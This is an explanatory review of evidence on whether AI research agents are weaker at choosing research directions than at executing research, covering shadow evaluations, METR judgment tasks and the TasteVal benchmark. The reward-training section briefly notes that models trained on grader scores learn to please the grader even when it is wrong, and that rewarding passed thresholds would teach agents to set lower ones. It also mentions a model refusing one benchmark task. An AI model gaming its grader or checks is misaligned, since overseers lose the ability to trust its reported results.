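# Are AI Agents Worse at Choosing Research Directions Than at Carrying Out Research, or Do They Only Measure That Way?

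## What the claimed gap is and how it could be measured

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and carries out research steps without a human approving each one. These agents now do much of the practical work in machine-learning research. They search the literature, write and debug code, run experiments and draft the report. Many studies find them weaker at deciding what to investigate and when to change course, and AI companies have been slower to delegate these decisions to them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites the evaluator METR, which assessed agents inside four leading labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

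Researchers disagree about whether the difference is a property of the agents or comes from the way people test them. The answer matters for how fast AI research could go if agents did all of it, because experiments use expensive computing time, and a researcher who chooses the right experiments learns more from the same computing time.

### An example project

Suppose a small language model gets worse at arithmetic when its developers train it to follow instructions. An agent with access to the model first chooses whether to investigate this or some other oddity. It chooses the arithmetic and guesses that the instruction data contain too few numbers. To test this, it decides to train two copies of the model, one on the original data and one on the same data with worked sums mixed in. It writes the training script, starts the runs, finds that one has run out of memory and crashed, fixes the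 fault and starts again. It then scores both copies on a set of sums, and the copy trained with extra sums does one percentage point better. The agent now has to decide whether to repeat the test with more data or drop the guess and try another, perhaps that the model has learned to answer too briefly to work anything out. Finally, it writes a report.

Execution means carrying out research that someone has already specified, which here includes writing and repairing the script, scoring the copies and reporting the result. Choosing a direction includes picking the question, choosing the comparison and deciding what to do about the one-point difference. Some decisions are hard to classify. An engineer might set the number of test sums without much thought, but with 1,000 sums, chance alone can easily put one of two equally good copies a point ahead.

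The model cannot do any of this by itself. It needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and feeds each result back to it in a loop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold gave the model a Linux machine, a running research log, other agents it could delegate work to, and readings of its spending and remaining time. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists, among the design choices for such a system, what information carries over between runs and how the system picks its next action. Both choices can affect how an agent chooses directions as well as how it carries out research, so any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together.

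### The parts of research taste

Research taste is the usual name for the judgment used to choose a research direction before anyone knows the outcome. *TastyBench*, a post about an early attempt to measure it in language models, divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste covers choosing a problem and noticing when an anomaly deserves investigation. Tactical taste covers designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. In the arithmetic project, choosing that question over the other oddities took strategic taste, and coming up with the idea of training two copies took tactical taste.

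This scheme has no separate category for the decision to abandon an approach. That decision draws on both kinds of taste, because the agent has to see that a one-point difference may be noise and judge whether pursuing another explanation would be a better use of the time left. It also depends on results that arrive in the middle of a project, so a test that ends when the agent hands in a proposal cannot measure it.

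Akhbari divides taste differently, into generative and evaluative taste. Generative taste is the rate at which a system proposes novel lines of work before it sees any score. Evaluative taste concerns how closely the score the system works towards matches the true quality of the research. A system could be good at the first and bad at the second, producing promising ideas but then pursuing the wrong ones. "Agents lack taste" can thus refer to several weaknesses, and evidence for one may not apply to the others. *TastyBench* lists the relation between tactical and strategic taste as an open question.

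### Why two benchmark scores do not show a gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Suppose an agent scores 93% on a coding benchmark and 40% on a benchmark of research ideas. The first score might be the share of its programs that pass their tests, and the second might be how often experts prefer its ideas to someone else's. These percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent codes well and has poor ideas. Adding human scores helps only a little. If experts get 97% and 70%, the agent trails by 4 points on the first benchmark and 30 on the second, but a point still means something different on each.

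The difficulty of the test items matters too. Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* that when a psychological test is too easy for a group, everyone scores near the top, which hides real differences, although the same test may work well in a weaker group. An easy coding benchmark could likewise hide a serious weakness in execution. *Discourse on measurement* gives a more general example from memory research, in which equal effects on memory strength produce unequal effects on the chance of recall because the relation between strength and recall is a curve.

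A common remedy is to divide each difference by the spread of the scores, which gives an effect size in standard deviations. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, did this for 912 AI-generated economics papers and 41 human-written papers from two leading journals. Two language models trained on publication decisions graded a short summary of each paper's idea, and another language model graded the execution of the full paper. The human papers scored higher by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution. Li split the overall gap in that proportion, attributing 71% to ideas and 29% to execution.

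Those percentages depend heavily on how ideas and execution were scored. Li notes that averaging the two idea graders' scores produced a larger effect than either grader's scores alone. Within the execution score, the human lead ranged from 0.08 standard deviations on robustness checks to 1.43 on explaining why an effect arises, so weighting the parts differently would change the total. The largest weight went to the identification strategy, the experiment design that lets an economist infer a cause from data. The summaries that the idea graders read also include this strategy, so it counts toward both scores. In a tournament that ranked whole papers, the execution score correlated more strongly with a paper's rank (0.40) than the idea score did (0.22). Weighting each gap by its correlation, a crude correction for how much each score contributes to a good paper, would change the split from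 71 and 29 percent to roughly 57 and 43.

Measuring a gap in standard deviations can also understate it, because unreliable measurement shrinks the observed difference between groups, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains. If graders of ideas are noisier than automatic tests of code, the gap in ideas will look smaller than it is.

### A definition of the gap

Both abilities need a single scale, and the obvious one is the quality of the finished research. Let R(c, e) be the quality of the result when c chooses the direction and e executes it, where each of the two is either a human (H) or an AI (A). R(H, H) is ordinary human research. R(A, H) is a project that an agent directs and a human carries out, and R(H, A) is the reverse. The gap is real if replacing the human chooser costs more than replacing the human executor:

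R(H, H) − R(A, H) > R(H, H) − R(H, A)

R(H, H) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves R(H, A) > R(A, H). The claim that agents are worse at choosing than at executing therefore amounts to a testable prediction that projects with a human director and an AI executor will turn out better than projects with an AI director and a human executor.

The invented numbers below show two cases. Research quality runs from 0 to 100, and the benchmark scores are the same in both.

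| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R(H, H) | 80 | 80 |
| R(H, A) | 74 | 65 |
| R(A, H) | 50 | 65 |
| Loss when the AI executes | 6 | 15 |
| Loss when the AI chooses | 30 | 15 |
| Coding benchmark, human and AI | 97 and 93 | 97 and 93 |
| Idea benchmark, human and AI | 70 and 40 | 70 and 40 |

In Case 1 the gap is real, since research quality drops 30 points because of poor choices of direction and only 6 because of poor execution. In Case 2 the two drops are equal, so there is no gap, but the benchmark losses are the same as in Case 1, with 4 points lost on coding and 30 on ideas. Case 2 could happen if the coding benchmark consists of short tasks, while the errors that spoil research are mistakes in long jobs that are hard to notice. Each point lost on the coding benchmark then corresponds to 3.75 points of research quality, and each point lost on the idea benchmark to half a point. These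 conversion rates can't be worked out from the benchmark scores alone.

Because the test depends on which of two results is better, graders only need to rank finished projects correctly, and their scale doesn't need even steps. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains the principle from measurement theory: stretching a scale can make two unequal differences equal, but it doesn't change the order of the values. So a finding that the gap exists can hold after a change of scale even when a claim such as "the loss from choosing is five times the loss from execution" does not. This applies to the median project, but a scale that gives more credit to rare breakthroughs can reverse the order of two averages.

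Agents can meet this definition without being bad at choosing. If they matched humans at choosing and surpassed them at execution, R(H, A) would still exceed R(A, H). H and A also need to be specified before the gap can be measured. H could be a professor or a first-year student, and an agent with a week's budget may choose differently from the same agent with a day's.

### Which tests fill which cells

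A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score quickly against a fixed measure. MLE-Bench, for example, enters agents in 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. A human has selected the problem and the agent does the rest, so if "choosing" means only problem selection, the score measures R(H, A). The scores of experts who attempt the same task measure R(H, H). However, the agent also decides which methods to try and which to drop, so its score does not measure execution alone. If "choosing" means experiment design, the same score measures R(A, A).

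Ratings of proposals don't fill any cell, because nobody carries out the research. Ratings of AI proposals are at best forecasts of R(A, H). In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI-written proposals scored 11 points lower than human papers in overall rating. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is a step further from the finished result. It asks models to judge research proposals and scores them by how well they agree with experienced AI safety researchers.

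Such forecasts can be wrong. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent 103 hours on average, and expert reviewers then graded the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones before execution (5.38 to 4.60 on a ten-point scale) but lower afterwards (3.41 to 3.97). This design measures R(H, H) and R(A, H) and puts the loss from AI choosing at 0.56 points, although with so few projects the difference could be chance. Participants could not substantially change the assigned method, so the figure leaves out the decision to abandon an approach. No agents executed projects, so the study provides no estimate of the loss from AI execution for comparison.

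End-to-end projects, in which the AI does everything, measure R(A, A). Li's economics papers are an example, with the journal articles as R(H, H). These two cells alone don't show how much of the difference is due to choosing. If an agent scored 50 and humans scored 80, the agent could equally be executing perfectly and choosing badly, or the reverse. The losses from choosing and from executing may not even add up to the total difference, for instance if agents tend to choose projects they can execute well. Some tests fix one of the choices to the one humans made. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) goes further and starts the agent at each stage from material in the human paper. That comes close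 to R(H, A) for the later stages, but its checklist for ideas also comes from the human paper, so an agent with a different good idea would score badly.

Other tests hold execution constant and vary the chooser. Kanke had agents propose experiments and gave all the proposals to separate AI executors, which allows comparisons between models but not with people. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had human experts and models direct the same coding agent, which measures R(H, A) and R(A, A), but only for experiment design.

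None of these studies measures both R(H, A) and R(A, H) with the same graders. Si and colleagues' experiment would need only one more group of projects to do so, in which agents execute the human ideas. Until someone runs that comparison, arguments for or against the gap have to rely on partial evidence about each loss.

### What a measurement artifact would be

The gap is a measurement artifact if benchmarks show agents further behind at choosing than at execution, but R(H, A) is no higher than R(A, H), as in Case 2. The tests may make the loss from AI execution look too small or the loss from AI choosing look too large.

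Benchmarks can also exaggerate a real gap. Suppose research quality falls by 20 points when an AI chooses the direction and by 12 when it carries out the research, but benchmarks measure these losses as 30 and 4. Agents would then be worse at choosing, but by 8 points rather than 26, and a lab that trusted the scores would put too little effort into checking the agents' code. Showing that a benchmark is biased therefore does not rule out a gap unless the bias is large enough to account for the whole measured difference between the two losses.

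## The view that the gap is real

People who think the gap is real accept that agents have become capable engineers, but they argue that most tests of AI research leave out the decisions that agents make badly. On a verifiable task, an agent can "hill-climb" by making a change, checking the score and keeping the change if the score went up. Kirgis and colleagues argue that hill-climbing does not help an agent choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again. They devised shadow evaluations to test those decisions, and the two they published in August 2026 are the main evidence for this view.

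### How the shadow evaluations worked

The researchers took their questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not find the answers online or remember them from its training. One paper came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Its question was whether developers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and coauthors, dealt with models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Such a model can lose accuracy without warning on unfamiliar data, such as records from a different hospital. The task was to design a detector for these drops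 that works without the correct answers for the new data.

Each paper's authors wrote the question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set a budget they thought would be enough for a substantive answer. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on its own model and further credit for renting GPUs, the chips that run the experiments. It had six days, including a one-day extension, while the authors had worked on their papers for months. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent could get feedback on its drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form.

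At the end, the papers' authors reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Table predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

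The agents did far better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and typeset complete papers. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in OpenClaw itself, which the researchers patched. This surprised the study's coauthors. Before the runs, nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

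In an earlier experiment by many of the same researchers, the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and shipped an iPhone app without help in a similar setup. Kirgis and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that agents can manage long technical projects when the goal is clear but struggle with some kinds of open-ended research.

### One run from first ideas to rejection

The run on table predictions shows what the researchers mean by poor judgment. The agent began by reading the literature and listing ways to detect a harmful change from inside the model, such as tracking which of its examples the model relies on most. Nguyen found these first hypotheses reasonable and similar to his own early approaches.

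The agent then tried six approaches and rejected every one within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. Its tests were small, and it had created the changes in the data artificially. Kirgis and colleagues call such tests underpowered, meaning they use too little data to detect an effect reliably, so a failed test is only weak evidence that the effect is absent. The agent also started with its most ambitious idea and moved on after each quick failure, so it ended up with its weakest.

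The agent then changed its goal from building a detector based on the model's internal signals to showing that those signals could not support one. It committed to this conclusion about 40 hours earlier than it had planned. Its technical work stayed careful. It traced repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. When a repeat of the experiments on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

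It also put the draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each of which ended in a "weak reject". The agent's final self-review raised the objection that later sank the paper: the failure of six statistics the agent had designed itself does not prove that no better one exists. The agent responded to criticism by adding caveats and checks and narrowing its claims, but it never went back to look for another approach.

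The finished paper reported that the internal signals gave no advantage and offered a simpler detector that used only the model's predictions. The task required a method that relies on how these models work internally, so this detector did not qualify. Its score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought the detector largely repeated published methods, and he called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

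Nguyen also wrote in his review that, in his own experience, the signals the agent tried do not work. So the agent was probably right to reject them, although its tests were too weak to justify that. Its more serious mistake came afterwards, when it treated a short list of failures as the answer and stopped looking.

In the personas run, the agent made the opposite error. It had planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it got encouraging results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours, although its instructions called for longer. Its planned main claim, that trained traits would carry over to behaviours outside the training, then failed an early test. A comparison that gave a rival method the same training budget later overturned the paper's new main claim, and a final nine-hour experiment also failed. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, observed that the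 agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". He did find it notable that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harm, did not make it misbehave more widely.

One agent accepted an idea too soon and the other gave up on its ideas too soon, but both decided on little evidence and then made only small adjustments. The weakness was therefore in experiment design and in deciding when to change course. The reviewers judged the agents' initial ideas to be good, and the runs provide no evidence about problem selection because the papers' authors supplied the questions.

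### How much two papers can show

These runs were end-to-end projects, so they measure only R(A, A). Kirgis and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the choices, but they base this on reading the logs and reviews. Nobody put a human in charge of the same agent or gave the agent's plan to a human team.

The papers lost some marks for execution, which includes reporting results. Both ran over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread. The personas paper had no charts of results in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15 figures. Nguyen could not tell from the text which of two detectors had produced one table. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public, since a poor copy would make the comparison unfair. But better writing would not have saved either paper, because the reviewers'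 central objections were to the choice of data and experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

The researchers list several weaknesses in their study. It consists of five runs, all using the same two questions. Two were trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, and the team thought the results too poor to send to the authors. Two were the main runs, and the fifth repeated the table-prediction task with another model and scaffold and produced most of the same failures. The agents also had no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results.

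The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were coauthors of the study. Africa's review shows how this could have affected their judgment. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". He was partly objecting that the agent had taken a different direction from his. But the agents' AI reviewers, which had no paper of their own to defend, raised many of the same criticisms. These reviewers listed them among minor criticisms, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

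The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and that this could have affected how it designed the test and read the results. In a survey before the runs, seven of twelve coauthors predicted that if the agents failed, the immediate cause would be a lack of creativity and judgment. Only one predicted an execution problem. People who expect a particular failure may find it more easily in a long log. To let others check, the team released the logs for the paper that has since become public.

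The coauthors disagree about whether the failure was a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", in which the agent gets stuck on a conclusion it reached early. The answer affects what the study shows about the gap. If the agent concluded that no detector could work because it reasons badly from evidence, the same weakness could also hurt its execution, for instance when it decides whether a bug explains a strange result. A weakness confined to choosing directions would fit the claimed gap better.

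### Judgment tasks and the practice of AI labs

METR has tested judgment with shorter tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of how well public models do work relevant to AI research. Two of the tasks required judgment that a program cannot score, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

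In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. This comes close to choosing a real research direction, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and how. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The two findings are compatible if a design can be a decent attempt and still not be good enough for METR to use, which is how *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the failure.

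There is no figure for how often human designs would pass. Experienced researchers also propose evaluations that their colleagues would never run. If one human design in ten were useful, a batch of ten would contain no useful designs about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A result of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the number of designs and a human comparison. The rise from clearly below the bar to borderline is easier to interpret because it compares models with earlier models, and it suggests that the weakness is shrinking.

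In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, for one of five tasks in a test of how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research. The skill matters because a research agent often has to judge reasoning that no program can check. The agent in the table-prediction run needed it when its own reviewer pointed out the flaw in its argument. But grading a finished argument differs from choosing an experiment, and a model might do one well and the other badly.

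Faisal reports that the length of software tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. No comparable rate exists for judgment, partly because METR has few tasks that test it.

Kanke examines both choosing and carrying out research in a single study. Agents read recent papers on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments at a time and ranked them by how much each was worth pursuing. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result when the AI executors' code ran again on a fresh machine. The rankings were less impressive. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the top choice of three AI auditors more often than a random pick would have been, but not measurably more often than the experiment the agent had written down first. With only seven source papers, the study could have missed a small benefit from ranking.

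Kanke cites METR's finding that four leading labs showed no sign of letting agents set research agendas or budgets. These companies spend heavily on experiments, so they would have a strong reason to let agents choose the experiments if agents did it well. But they might also keep that choice because managers have to answer for budgets, or because they do not want to give control of their research to a system whose aims they cannot verify. The lack of delegation therefore reflects how much the labs trust agents as well as how skilled the agents are.

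### The argument from checkable rewards

The usual explanation for the gap starts from the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

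1. Reinforcement learning works best with rewards that are quick and easy to check.
2. Execution supplies such rewards.
3. Direction-choosing rarely does.
4. Skill learned from checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other tasks.

If all four premises hold, recent training should have improved execution much more than direction-choosing. The conclusion depends on the last premise, which often goes unstated, because if skill carried over fully, training on code would improve research taste as well.

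Reinforcement learning can work without quick, checkable rewards. Companies also train chatbots on human ratings and on grades from other models, but the model then learns to do whatever pleases the grader, even when the grader is wrong. Slow rewards are also expensive. If every attempt were a project on the scale of the shadow evaluations, 10,000 attempts could use up to $30 million in model credits alone, whereas a program can test a piece of code in seconds. And one grade at the end of a six-day project doesn't show which decisions raised or lowered it.

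Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic reviewer of research would remove much of this difficulty. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' self-reviews never accepted a paper that the human experts later rejected. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. One of the outside tools did recommend accepting early drafts. The premise therefore holds for now, but it depends on how good automatic reviewers become.

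**Rewards for execution.** Much of execution is easy to check, and so to reward in training, because code runs or crashes and a program can compare a result with a target. The record of progress is consistent with these rewards helping. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. On them, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as both heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so the speed-up can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

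The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a problem for a simple version of the argument. A program can also score its machine-learning tasks, yet progress on them did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on WeirdML's unusual conditions, in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. If the explanation about training is right, a checkable reward is not enough to speed up progress, and developers also have to train for the task. Agents' weak choices of direction might then be partly a result of what companies have decided to work on so far.

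Parts of execution are also hard to check. A script can run without errors while comparing the wrong things, and no simple test detects an unreadable paper. If the argument is right, agents should be weak at these parts too. Both rejected papers were indeed badly written.

**Rewards for choosing a direction.** Large choices lack quick rewards. It may take years to show whether a research question was worth pursuing, and researchers seldom find out what the questions they passed over would have produced. Smaller choices can get results quickly. In Kanke's study, an executor had at most 45 minutes on a single GPU for each experiment. Some researchers already use such results to train models. Kanke cites Vasu and colleagues (2025), who ran every candidate experiment to train a model that scores hypotheses, and Si and colleagues (2026), who used large batches of executed ideas for training.

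But a quick result doesn't show whether the choice was good. The agents in Kanke's study had to state in advance a threshold that each result would pass. In one case, four sets of proposals included a test of the same idea, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the tests required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 points and failed. Rewarding the agents for passing would have taught them to set lower thresholds.

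It might also have discouraged ambition. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers rated as both non-obvious and going beyond the source paper. Only 25% of their sound experiments passed their thresholds, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, partly because the two GPT models usually set a stricter statistical test. Small research choices often produce fast, checkable results, but a program can easily check only whether a prediction came true, and an experiment can be worth running even if its prediction fails.

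The evidence on whether skill transfers from checkable tasks is thin, and some of it counts against the argument. In a year, models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline on designing evaluations, a task with no automatic score. Either skill from checkable tasks carries over to some extent, or developers have found other ways to train judgment. The good opening hypotheses in the shadow evaluations also show that models pick up some research judgment, perhaps from the many papers in their training data. The argument therefore gives reason to expect that agents will improve more slowly at choosing directions than at execution, but no reason to think that they can't learn to choose directions.

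Even if all its premises are true, the argument explains why a gap would arise but does not establish that one exists. The same argument also implies that low scores may be partly due to errors in grading, because if nobody can quickly check whether a choice of direction was good, researchers who test agents on such choices have the same difficulty as the companies that train them.

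## The view that the gap is mostly a measurement artifact

Two rejected papers and a few judgment tasks don't rule out the possibility that the tests exaggerate how far agents lag at choosing research directions. Coding benchmarks may overstate how well agents execute, because the tasks are short and tidy and some answers may have leaked into training data. Agents may also be better at choosing directions than their scores suggest, because they get little time to think during the tests and the graders are unreliable. Many tests have no human baseline, so readers assume that a low score puts an agent below a human researcher. If all of this is true, the measured gap could be an artifact.

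This view combines objections that different people have raised against different tests. No one defends it as a whole, and some of those people think agents do have weaker judgment than researchers.

### Who raises each objection

Commenters on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the post that introduced Anthropic's benchmark of research proposals, complained that its scores understate how well models choose research directions. When choosing between two proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. One commenter pointed out that the researchers who set the answers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, which the models could not do. Another estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little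 and could not search the web.

The author who replied conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They also argued that a model with more time to think should gain at least as much as one that imitates a discussion. But extra thinking helped only Fable 5, so too little thinking can explain only part of the shortfall.

The complaint about missing human scores applies to *TastyBench*, which judged models by citation velocity, the speed at which papers gather citations. *TastyBench* expressed confidence that leading models did not have superhuman taste, but called it "dicey" to say that they were clearly worse than people. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about the same benchmark, asked whether a human researcher could score well on it. Without a human score, a model's low score may only show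 that the task is hard.

Even with a human comparison, the result depends on which human decisions a test includes. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic staff picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20%. A model with win rates of 64% and 20% would match researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were detours, which seems unlikely. Anthropic still counts research taste as a human advantage "for now".

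None of these people argues that execution scores are too high. That objection comes from general worries about coding benchmarks.

### How TasteVal separates choosing from coding

The strongest evidence for this view is TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. The best model they tested chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are generally bad at deciding what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn do not claim that the gap is an artifact.

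The benchmark divides the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either a human expert or the model under test, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher describes each experiment in words and never sees the code. The Coder is not told whether it is working for a person or a model, and it must leave research decisions to the Researcher. If a description lacks something important, the Coder sends it back instead of supplying the missing detail. Two other AI models check the messages in both directions, and one rejects any report in which the Coder interprets a result or suggests a next step. A model therefore can't score well just because it programs well.

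Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that no model can have seen the solutions. The tasks involve text or images and cover problems such as choosing training data, adapting an existing model and making a model resist hostile prompts. They published one example task, which is not part of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and selects 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting clean text, with every language counting equally.

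A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million unfiltered tokens. The pool contains only about 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would read every Zulu page four or five times. The Coder trains the model and reports the error for each language. The Researcher then has to decide what to change. It might give Zulu a smaller share, or look for a way to remove the menus, spam and machine translations that fill much of the pool.

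Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Only time when the GPU is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so the time a Researcher spends thinking between experiments counts only toward the overall limit. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but its final score comes from a separate test set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budget, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each of the 20 models made six attempts at each task.

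### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as efficiency in the use of computing time. They compare how long the expert and the model take to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish on the same score, so they use the final score of whichever run did worse:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach that score ÷ GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

The run with the lower final score counts as having needed its whole budget to reach that score. In the paper's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. The model first reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes on 1.5, so its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If a weaker model finished on 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10 hours, that model's multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25x.

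A model's overall figure is the geometric mean across its runs and tasks, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x. A direct comparison with an expert doesn't count any improvement beyond the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier strong one, Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the result into human terms using models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

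They also report a performance multiplier, which ignores speed and compares only final scores, on a scale where a crude starting solution is 0 and the expert's final result is 1. The model in the paper's example has a performance multiplier of 1.5x.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
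| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

The 95% confidence interval (CI) gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1, so it is the only one that clearly beat the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by a factor of ten or more between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but leaving that task out for every model changes Opus 5.5's result only slightly, to 2.25.

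Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any single model's figure. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% CI 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of speeding up.

The two measures can diverge like this because progress usually slows late in a run. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, while a model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. The model counts as twice as efficient, but its final result is only 10% better. Similarly, Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.30 but a performance multiplier of 1.14. The compute multiplier matters to a lab that is short of computing time, but the performance multiplier is more relevant to whether AI choices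 lower the quality of finished research. By that measure, the best models are slightly ahead of the experts.

### How the models and the experts worked

The models got these results despite handling evidence less carefully than the best experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation, so in the arithmetic project described earlier, it might have accepted the one-point difference as real.

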